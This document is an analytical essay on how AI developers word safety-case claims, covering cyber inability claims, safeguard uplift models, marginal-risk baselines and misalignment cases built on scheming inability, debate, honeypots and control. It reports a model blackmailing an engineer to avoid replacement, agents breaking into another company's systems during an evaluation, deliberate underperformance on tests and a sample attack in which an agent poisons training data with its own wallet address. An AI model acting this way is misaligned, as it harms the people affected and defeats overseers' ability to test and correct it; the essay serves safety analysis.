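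The claim is that the system cannot raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. The template defines this "uplift" as reaching the equivalent of a higher tier, so an attacker who launches fifty times as many attacks but stays in the same tier has received no uplift. Similarly, the NCSC's report found that the new hacking tools gave typical attackers no new capability, but that AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Goemans and colleagues leave the volume of attacks for further research, which now looks like a serious omission.

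They advise developers to test at least the easiest risk models, because a system that cannot help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with sophisticated ones. That reasoning fits human hackers, who mostly learn simple things first, but AI systems don't follow that order as reliably. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports how two OpenAI models did on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 63%, 30% and 39%. The small differences could be noise, but a developer that had tested Sol only on the Easy challenges would have had no reason to think it couldn't do the harder ones.

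The next step is to turn the risk model into tasks. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. These challenges are easy to grade because the player either finds the string or doesn't. There are two suites of tasks, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them.

To choose the maximum score, the developer needs to know how people do on the same tasks. Suppose non-experts with only an internet search solve 10% of the tasks and apprentices solve 40%. A non-expert who solves 35% with the AI system's help has improved a lot but is still below the apprentices' level. The developer would want to set the maximum below 40%, because paid volunteers in a study may try less hard than criminals. Goemans and colleagues also point out that evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks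 the system is bad at, and that an average score can hide how separate skills reinforce one another in a real attack.

In the test, the non-expert could ask the system questions in a chat window, or the system could work through the tasks as an agent, with or without hints from a person. The template allows for several set-ups because an attacker with some programming skill could build an agent that is more dangerous than the chat window, and a study that only had people typing questions would miss that risk.

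Finally, a low score can result from weak testing as well as from a lack of capability. Thorough testers try many prompts, give the system tools such as a web browser, and train it further on examples of successful attacks. Even so, they may draw out less capability than a nation state that can train the system on a private collection of software flaws. The system might also underperform on purpose, which Goemans and colleagues consider less relevant to misuse than to systems with aims of their own.

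The template treats each of these claims as true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could assign probabilities instead. If each of the seven assumptions in the table's right-hand column is 95% likely to hold, independently of the others, the chance that all seven hold is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. If any assumption failed, the low test score would no longer be a good reason to think the system is safe, though the failure would not prove that the system is dangerous.

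### "Does not reach", "may reach" and "cannot rule out"

OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of models after release. To prove that a model lacks a capability, the developer needs an upper bound, because a lower bound can only prove that a capability is present.

Suppose, unrealistically, that a single number could express hacking ability. Let K be the threshold, m the best score the testers obtained, and g the most that further effort could plausibly add. Then:

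- if m ≥ K, the model reaches the threshold;
- if m + g < K, it does not reach the threshold;
- if m < K ≤ m + g, the developer cannot rule out that it does.

If the threshold is 80 and g is 15, a model that scores 60 is below the threshold, but the developer cannot tell whether a model that scores 70 is. Better testing reduces g and so narrows the range of scores that leave the developer unsure.

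In careful use, "may reach" is a stronger statement than "cannot rule out", though the two sound similar. "May reach" suggests some positive reason for suspicion, such as a steep rise in scores. "We cannot rule it out" would be true even of a model that nobody had tested.

Who bears the burden of proof depends on what the developer claims and when it adds safeguards. A developer that claims its model does not reach the threshold has to prove it, since reviewers of a safety case assume the model is dangerous until shown otherwise. A developer that says its model "may reach" the threshold needs only some grounds for suspicion. If the developer adds safeguards only after a model has definitely crossed the threshold, a model whose status is uncertain can be released without them, and staff who want safeguards have to prove that it is dangerous. If the developer adds safeguards whenever it cannot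 rule out a crossing, anyone who wants to omit them has to show that the model is below the threshold.

OpenAI's documents use both approaches. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that a model is below the High and Critical thresholds if its scores on automated tests stay under marks the company set beforehand. The group can also ask for deeper research, and it weighs the quality of the tests as well as the scores. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" a crossing, even without direct evidence. This rule is more cautious, but OpenAI presents it there as an example of past practice, which is weaker than a promise to always follow it.

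OpenAI's models were approaching the High threshold for cybersecurity by the end of 2025. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that scores on a capture-the-flag exercise had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. This "may reach" statement lets the company prepare safeguards before it knows whether a model has reached the threshold. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity.

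### Astra and the Critical threshold

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit, with suitable tools, previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. To claim that its model is below Critical, a developer has to show that the model can do neither.

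OpenAI changed its description of Astra twice in less than a month:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position on Astra and Critical |
|---|---|
| 7 August | It cannot rule out that Astra has the capability |
| 18 August | Preliminary evidence suggests that Astra may meet the threshold |
| 1 September | Astra meets the threshold |

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI based its position on early tests and expert assessments. Without waiting for proof, the company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor all uses of the model as an agent, including in training.

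Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said of the same decision that the company had "determined that Astra may have critical cyber capabilities on August 7". OpenAI therefore used "cannot rule out" and "may" interchangeably. This did little harm here, because the company had positive evidence from the start and took precautions under both descriptions. In a safety case, a reviewer should ask which of the two the developer means.

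By then OpenAI had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. This was partly because of Astra and partly because other OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a cyber evaluation.

The evidence for the September judgement is in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The answers might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, Astra built one attack that escaped from a hardened web browser and took over the computer's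 command line, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

Waiting for more examples before treating Astra as Critical would be odd, even though a browser and an operating system may not strictly count as "many" critical systems. Both kinds of system run on a huge number of computers, and mistakenly treating Astra as Critical does much less harm than mistakenly treating it as harmless.

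The exact wording also affects what OpenAI has to do. Under the 2025 framework, the company must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. If it only forecasts that a model will become Critical, it must apply extra safeguards during development. In August, while the question was still open, OpenAI held back its larger training runs and continued smaller ones under tighter controls. That response is more consistent with a forecast that Astra would become Critical than with a finding that it already was.

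### Thresholds that include a forecast

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is met if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models.

If the threshold had covered only observed speed-ups, Anthropic could have used the same evidence to claim that the threshold had not been met. Because it includes the words "or expected", a developer claiming to be below the threshold has to defend a forecast as well as a measurement. The forecast will be harder for outsiders to check, but it gives the developer time to prepare.

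Even the measurement is open to dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research.

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that the same progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the second condition a "lagging indicator". If progress that used to take 20 weeks took only 4, the condition would not be met until that pace had lasted several months, and by then the company might have several new generations of models. The first condition can give an earlier warning, but only if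 people can agree on what makes a research scientist superhuman.

### What remains of the 2024 cyber claim

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models were not capable enough to pose severe cyber risks, even without safeguards. This is the kind of inability claim that Goemans and colleagues had in mind. Less than a year and a half later, it no longer held for the strongest models.

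Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) show how quickly things changed. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder networks, including one called Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no entry route planted by its designers.

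In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into that network without human help in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. This is the right condition for testing an inability claim, which is supposed to hold without any safeguards, but it makes the result a poor guide to what an ordinary customer can do with Astra. The result also calls for caution because nobody was defending the network, a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, and the test simulated a company rather than a power grid.

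Still, it now seems very hard to claim that Astra, without safeguards, cannot raise a data analyst to the level of someone with a year or two in cybersecurity. The analyst would hardly need to learn anything, because the model can do the work alone. Cost would not be much of an obstacle either, since AISI put the median GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168, well within the $1,000 that the template allows a non-expert.

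Sol's failures do not support the claim for slightly weaker models. OpenAI rated Sol as High in cybersecurity, and a model can fail against AISI's hardest network while still giving an amateur substantial help with an easier one. A developer that wants to show inability at the non-expert's level has to test at that level.

Narrower inability claims may still hold at the top of the scale. Neither Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of Irregular's Elite challenges, so a developer might try to argue that Astra cannot match the best human attackers. That claim would not cover most of the people who might misuse it. The template's claim is empty for well-resourced nation states, which are the highest tier. Uplift means reaching a higher tier, so by definition no AI system could uplift them, however much it helped.

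The template remains useful for small or specialised models that are bad at hacking. A developer can still claim that Astra poses no unacceptable cyber risk, but it needs a different argument. OpenAI made that change in its September statement, which accepted that Astra was Critical and based the case for release on the safeguards.

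## Claims that safeguards keep added risk below a threshold

A developer whose model could give attackers real help can argue that safeguards prevent enough of that help, but can no longer argue that the model is incapable of giving it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) develops this argument for a hypothetical AI assistant. The developer's tests have already shown that, without safeguards, the assistant would meaningfully help someone attempting a large-scale harm.

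The safeguards include refusal training, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), identity checks, account bans and cash rewards for people who report weaknesses. The safety case has to show that these safeguards together keep the risk below a limit, T.

### From a risk level to a number

Company safety frameworks usually sort models into levels with names such as "medium" and "high". A developer can't compare an estimate of harm with a name, so it first has to put numbers on the boundaries between levels. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues don't prescribe a unit, but suggest expected deaths per year or expected financial damage.

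They take T from a lower level than the assistant would reach without safeguards, because a capable assistant with safeguards should carry about as much risk as a less capable one without them. Suppose a company is willing to release "medium" models with no special precautions, and its experts estimate that such a model causes at most 0.05 catastrophes per decade on average, or one every 200 years. In this example the company sets its own limit, so it would use 0.05 as T for its "high" model.

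A limit on expected deaths accounts for the size of a disaster, unlike a limit on the probability of "at least 1,000 deaths". But it treats a one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people the same as the certain death of 1,000.

### Two wordings of the top-level claim

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues word their top-level claim in two ways, and an assistant can satisfy one without satisfying the other. The first is that the assistant "does not pose risk above a certain level", which they define as expected harm above T. The second is that it "does not increase risks in class X above some threshold T".

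Suppose the expected number of catastrophes of some kind per decade is 0.10 without the assistant and 0.13 with it, and the threshold T is 0.05. The assistant adds 0.03, which is below T, so the claim about added risk is true, but the claim about absolute risk is false because 0.13 is above T.

No safeguard could make the absolute claim true, because the risk was already 0.10 before the developer did anything and would still be 0.10 if the developer withdrew the assistant. This is a good reason to prefer the added-risk claim, which is about something the developer controls. But a reader who sees only "risk below the threshold" may not realise that the total risk was twice the threshold to begin with and has since grown by 30%.

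"Adds no more than T" would be a clearer wording, and it is what the calculation by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues can support. "Pose" could mean only the risk that the assistant itself causes, which would make their two wordings agree. But they also write of the "risk posed" in a scenario with no assistant, where it can only mean the total risk. "Increase above T" is also ambiguous, since it could mean pushing the total past T.

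### How the uplift model works

The calculation, which they call an uplift model, estimates the risk with the assistant and subtracts the risk without it. Each of the two risks has the same form:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of serious attempts, *D* is the expected damage from each success, *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds, and *f(t)* describes how long people are prepared to keep trying. The integral is the average chance of success. Threat experts estimate *a*, *D*, *f(t)* and the chance of success without the assistant. Tests of the assistant without safeguards help them estimate how much better attackers would do with unrestricted help.

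To measure the safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests typical of the route to harm. A red team, meaning people paid to test the safeguards, tries to get useful answers, and the developer records how long this takes. The developer adds the delay caused by account bans, which it assesses separately.

The safeguards reduce risk in this model by taking up the attacker's time. If an amateur would have a 4% chance of success after 30 days with the unrestricted assistant, and the safeguards add 60 days, the amateur reaches 4% only after 90 days, by which time most people may have given up.

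To continue the example, suppose there are 10 attempts per decade and every success is one catastrophe:

| Situation | Average chance of success | Expected catastrophes per decade | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 0.10 | (baseline) |
| Assistant without safeguards | 4% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 1.3% | 0.13 | 0.03 |

Anyone who wants to reuse the model should check the formulas first. The printed equation for the risk without the assistant contains the success curve for the assistant without safeguards, apparently by mistake. Using it as printed would give an added risk of 0.13 − 0.40 = −0.27, and any safeguards that slowed people down at all would meet the threshold.

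A subtler problem is that the rule for delays assumes attackers keep putting the same requests to the assistant, however long that takes. Very strong safeguards can therefore push the calculated chance of success below what people would achieve with no assistant. A sensible attacker would give up on the assistant and use a search engine. The developer can correct for this by never letting the calculated chance with the assistant fall below the chance without it.

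Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, though they think a developer can make them all conservative. One of these assumptions is that the number of attempts stays the same whether or not the assistant is available. If the assistant encouraged three more people to try, 13 attempts at 1.3% would give 0.169 catastrophes per decade. The added risk would be 0.069, above the limit, even though the safeguards worked as well as before.

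Supporters of comparison often argue that differences in risk are easier to measure than absolute levels. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason, that catastrophes are rare and leave little data. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparison for AI systems that replace an existing process, because the correct answers needed to score either the system or the process are often unavailable.

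That advantage only partly carries over to the uplift model. The developer can tell whether the assistant adds any risk by comparing two chances of success, but showing that it adds less than 0.05 also requires *a* and *D*, which are largely expert guesses. With 20 attempts per decade instead of 10, the added risk doubles to 0.06 and the claim fails. The paper calls this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but considers it better than no model.

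### What the claim leaves out

The calculation covers "novices", defined as individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Two people who pooled $20,000 each would fall outside this definition. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it and follows one route to harm, pathway Y.

In the summary version, sub-claim C1 is that the assistant can pose risks of the relevant class only by helping novices along pathway Y. This single sub-claim therefore rules out such risks from helping trained scientists or funded groups, and from any other route. The evidence for C1 is one line, an expert assessment of capability test results, whereas the branch about novices has eleven sub-claims.

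C1 is an inability claim, so the safety case still depends on the kind of argument it was supposed to replace. C1 may also be harder to defend than the original claim, because a model that can give a novice meaningful help with a weapon might well save an expert some time too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another for helping a well-resourced team develop new ones without a world-leading specialist. A developer could make an excellent case for the first threshold that barely addresses the second.

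The longer version of C1 is too weak to support the top-level claim. It rules out only that another route could raise the risk *above the threshold*, so each may still add a little. As with separate risk domains, the total can then exceed the threshold even though no single route does, so the top-level claim can be false even if C1 and the claim about pathway Y are both true. This version of C1 also doesn't mention novices, so the risk from experts who use pathway Y is left to a calculation that didn't include them.

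The two-week minimum suits harms that take months of work. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues warn that their approach is difficult to justify when a few requests can do serious damage, or when the damage comes quickly. Cyberattacks now seem to be such a case. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in about five hours, so a developer could hardly assume that every successful attacker will need two weeks.

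### The choice of baseline

An added-risk claim also needs a baseline, and the misuse sketch describes its baseline in two ways. One is a world in which "the AI assistant is not deployed", which presumably still contains other companies' assistants. The other is "No AI assistant deployed", which could mean a world with no assistants at all. The choice of baseline could decide whether the added risk stays below the threshold, as these invented figures show. The risk with the new assistant is 0.13 in every row.

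| Baseline | Risk in the baseline | Added risk | Below T = 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the technology of 2023 | 0.04 | 0.09 | No |
| Today's tools and rivals' models, but nothing from this developer | 0.10 | 0.03 | Yes |
| The same, plus the developer's previous model | 0.12 | 0.01 | Yes |

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers have no shared baseline for judging added risk. They variously use human performance, earlier states of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), most company frameworks compare new models with existing AI, which can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

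European transport regulators already apply a comparative principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system may not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This in effect sets the threshold T to zero, so the assistant in the example would fail because it adds 0.03.

A new train usually replaces an old one, so total risk does not rise if each new train is at least as safe as its predecessor. Lee and colleagues discuss similar cases in AI, where a system takes over from people or software that nobody formally certified, and "no worse than before" is about the best claim available. But a new frontier model is often used alongside existing ones. Ten assistants that are each as safe as the first could still do more harm than one, at least for harms that grow with the number of users.

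Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raise a further difficulty because users can remove their safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the added risk as minimal if a release only copies abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. That seems right, but the paper also recommends lighter checks for open models that are much less capable than the best closed models. Capability is a poor basis for this comparison because it leaves out the effect of safeguards. In the example, the closed assistant leads to 0.13 catastrophes per decade with its safeguards and 0.40 without them. The rate for a somewhat weaker open model without safeguards could easily fall between these figures, which would make it more dangerous than the safeguarded closed model.

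### Small increases that add up

Suppose ten releases in a row each add 0.04 to the total risk, measured against the world just before that release. Each is below the limit of 0.05, but together they raise the total risk from 0.10 to 0.50. Critics call this the "boiling frog" problem. A developer can exploit it by splitting one large step, which would fail, into several small ones. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* adds that the effect grows with the number of developers, so if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

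A single reckless competitor can also raise the baseline risk. If a rival released an equally capable assistant with no safeguards, the risk in the example would rise to 0.40. Attackers could get unrestricted help from the rival's assistant, so the careful developer's assistant might add almost no risk, even if the developer removed its own safeguards. The developer's safety case would look stronger, even though the overall risk would be four times as high as before.

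A commenter objects that the post overstates each developer's share of the risk. The commenter imagines three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and a 90% chance that the first such AI does so. The overall risk is 89.28%. With only two developers it would be 86.4%, so the third adds just 2.88 percentage points. The arithmetic is right, but the example counts against added-risk claims. Even with a nearly 90% chance of extinction, each developer could truthfully say that its own project adds less than 3 points, and so pass a 5-point limit.

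Courts have faced this problem. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at that mine. Some legal systems hold all five operators liable regardless.

The obvious remedy is a fixed baseline. With the baseline kept at the original 0.10, the second of the ten releases would bring the added risk to 0.08 and fail. But a fixed baseline also holds each developer responsible for risk that others have added. If rivals have already raised the risk to 0.16, a new model that adds none would fail too, even though blocking it wouldn't reduce the risk.

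*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether their baseline includes modern AI, and that they prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. It would be better still to report both the increase over today's world, which helps judge a single release, and the increase over a fixed year, which shows whether the industry as a whole has added too much risk. Only a government, or an agreement between developers, could do much about the industry-wide increase.

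### Whether rivals' releases can change the standard

By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to added risk relative to competitors, according to Williams and colleagues. Meta's February 2025 framework went furthest. It classed a model as critical risk only if a given catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Two equally dangerous models released on the same day could therefore each fall outside the definition because the other was available.

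In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a clause that allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires the company to rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The framework containing the clause remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach, alongside a newer document the company wrote for regulators.

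Competitors can affect OpenAI's decisions even without that clause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

The case for such clauses is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can switch to another. For misuse, this holds only if attackers know about the other model, can switch easily and gain nothing by using both. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions will be met. They also point out that a company may overestimate a rival's abilities or fail to notice its safeguards, especially when the mistake would save money. The argument hardly works for accidents, because if one assistant gives dangerous health advice, a second with the same fault exposes more people to it.

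Anthropic's policy used to have a similar clause, under which the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. The version in force from July 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

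The policy does make it harder for Anthropic to justify going ahead by comparing itself with other developers. Its risk reports must analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on its own small contribution to that risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to press for regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

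Anthropic defines this reasoning in terms of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic may be unable to avoid these risks alone, but governments could, as could developers acting together. Anthropic also promises that if it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a competitor's progress can lower the standard for a model that has not changed.

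## Claims that a system will not cause harm by its own actions

When the danger is misuse, a safety case can treat the attacker and the AI system separately. When the danger is misalignment, meaning that the system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend, the system itself is the possible attacker. What it says about its aims is weak evidence, and it may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

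A system can also cause harm before any customer uses it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a system that deliberately does badly in tests, so that its developer underrates the danger, and a system that poisons the training data of its successor. Both could happen inside the company, so a claim about public release alone would not cover them.

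A developer can claim that a system could not cause the harm, would not cause it, or is unlikely to. One of these claims can be true while another is false. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) cite tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted to blackmail an engineer in 84% of simulated scenarios where it faced replacement. But they thought the models of the time were probably incapable of an advanced manipulation attack on a real company. A claim that the model would not try was therefore false, at least in simulation, even though a claim that it could not succeed may well have been true.

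### It could not

Balesni and colleagues write the probability that a system causes an unacceptable outcome by scheming as a product:

P(harm by scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme)

The vertical bar means "given that". If a system has a 50% chance of being able to scheme, a 10% chance of scheming if it is able to, and a 2% chance of causing the harm if it schemes, the probability that it schemes and causes the harm is 0.1%. The probabilities can be multiplied because each one after the first takes the previous step as given.

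An inability argument can show that either the first or the last term of the product is small. "Scheming inability" means that the system cannot work out and carry out a covert plan. "Harm inability" means that a scheming system could not do enough damage even without safeguards. The great advantage of both arguments is that they don't depend on the middle term, so the developer doesn't have to know the system's goals.

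To scheme, on this account, a system must realise that somebody with opposing goals has influence over it, and then play along temporarily, evade oversight or try to change the other party's goals. Balesni and colleagues distinguish scheming reasoning that is plainly visible in the system's output, reasoning that the system disguises there, and reasoning that leaves no visible trace. A developer that reads all the output might be able to tolerate the visible kind.

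Their worked example concerns an AI agent that prepares training data for other models inside an AI company. The top-level claim is that deploying the agent poses no unacceptable risk during its one-year lifetime. The example develops only one branch, the claim that the agent is unlikely to poison the data in that year. For instance, the agent might replace some cryptocurrency addresses in a set of invoices with the address of a wallet it controls, so that a model trained on the data would misdirect a customer's payments.

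Both inability arguments fail. The imagined agent does well on most tests of visible scheming, and no one will monitor its reasoning at all times. When testers tell it to carry out the wallet attack in a simulation, it succeeds about half the time. The developer therefore turns to control. In a control sketch, the developer assumes that the system will try to cause harm and argues that monitoring, human review and shutdown would stop it.

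Inability is also harder to test here than for misuse, because a model that can scheme may score low on purpose. Balesni and colleagues say it would be circular for the developer to assume the model can't do this, since that ability is part of what is being tested. They suggest training the model on good answers to half of the tasks and then testing it on the other half, since a model that has just learned to do well should find it hard to score low deliberately. This works only if the model cannot resist the training and the good answers are at least as good as the best it could give.

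Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the idea in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They claim that a model that fails their tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming in real use. Five tests measure stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. Eleven measure situational awareness, the ability to reason about itself and its surroundings in ways that help it reach a goal. If both abilities are necessary for scheming, a model that lacks either one is safe in this respect. None of the frontier models they tested showed a worrying level of either ability, though that result is now only of historical interest.

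Both of these inability claims cover only scheming, not damage that a model causes openly. An agent that breaks into someone's server because that is the quickest way to finish its task, and then reports it, has not schemed. To rule out such behaviour, a developer needs another branch in its safety case.

### It would not

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) supports the claim that a system will not take actions that could lead to extreme harm, even though it is capable of them. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate, in which one AI system criticises another's answers, a judge decides which one argued better, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth, even when the judge could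 not have detected them alone.

The argument has four main claims:

1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest during deployment.
4. The deployment context tolerates some errors.

Claim 1 needs evidence that the agent tried enough different strategies in training, because training can't reward an honest answer the agent never gives. To support claim 3, the developer keeps training the agent during deployment.

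Claim 4 is needed because the word "mostly" in claim 2 allows exceptions. Suppose the agent reports on 5,000 experiments a year and 0.2% of its reports, or ten, are dishonest. If those ten are scattered over unrelated questions, other researchers will probably fail to reproduce the results and move on. If all ten concern whether the company's next model is safe to release, they could determine whether it is released. The rate of dishonesty is the same in both cases, so the developer has to show both that errors are rare and that they cannot be concentrated where they would do the most damage. A single leak of the model's weights would be worse still, because nobody could undo it.

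In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the claim that a system "would not" cause harm means that it is rarely dishonest, in a setting that can tolerate occasional dishonesty. The phrase sounds like a statement about the system's character that should hold anywhere, but moving the same agent to a job that tolerates less dishonesty would invalidate the case. The paper concludes that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

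A developer can test more directly what a system would do by giving it opportunities to misbehave. Balesni and colleagues include such a test in their example to support the control argument, though they don't think it would be enough by itself. In the example, the developer builds 1,000 "honeypots", realistic situations in which a misaligned agent would seem to have a lot to gain, such as by disabling its oversight. The agent behaves safely and honestly in 99.9% of them, so the safety case puts the rate of misaligned behaviour at no more than 0.1%.

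That overstates the evidence. One failure in 1,000 trials gives a best estimate of 0.1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 0.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. The argument also relies on a misaligned agent revealing itself in the honeypots before it does any harm in deployment, and this agent has revealed itself once. If the developer claims that the agent "would not" act badly, the failure is a counterexample that the developer must explain, whereas under the claim that it "rarely does", the failure is one data point among 1,000.

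Dassanayake and colleagues consider current methods largely insufficient for showing that a system would not attempt manipulation. Honeypot results may be misleading if the system detects the test. Training records can show that the developer consistently discouraged deception, but not that the effect will last in deployment.

### It is unlikely to

A developer that cannot prove either that a system could not cause harm or that it would not can combine partial evidence for both and claim that harm is improbable. Anthropic has done this in a series of reports on its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute substantially to later catastrophes. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes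 a second wording, that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to such outcomes. In this wording, "significant" refers to probability and "significantly" to the model's share in causing the harm, and neither is given a number.

In February 2026, Anthropic again rated the risk "very low but not negligible", this time for Claude Opus 4.6. In August it raised its estimate to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason.

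The February and August ratings may not cover the same harm. In February, Anthropic counted "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations as one way for a model to cause a catastrophe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August version leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code. If so, the rating rose even though the definition of harm narrowed, so the real increase was larger than the two labels show.

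Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the overall claim that the risk from misalignment is low. Risk here means the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that safeguards do not prevent. The claim mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model for internal use, as they stood in mid-July, and it covers use inside and outside the company. Eight numbered claims support it.

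| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models have strong "covert capabilities", meaning that they could undermine oversight without detection | unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | low |
| 3 | Severe misalignment across a wide range of situations that Anthropic has missed | very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts and that Anthropic has missed | low |
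| 5 | Mitigation of catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | likely |
| 6 | Mitigation of catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed | somewhat likely |
| 7 | The list of threats that Anthropic considered | sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately | low |

The structure behind the table is a sum. Anthropic divides the risk into three kinds of misalignment (known, unknown and pervasive, unknown and context-dependent) and breaks each into three factors:

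R = Σ p × h × u

Here *p* is the probability that this kind of misalignment exists, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Claims 2 to 6 describe most of these factors in words rather than numbers. Claim 1 supports several of the other claims but does not correspond to a factor. Claims 7 and 8 cover what the sum leaves out.

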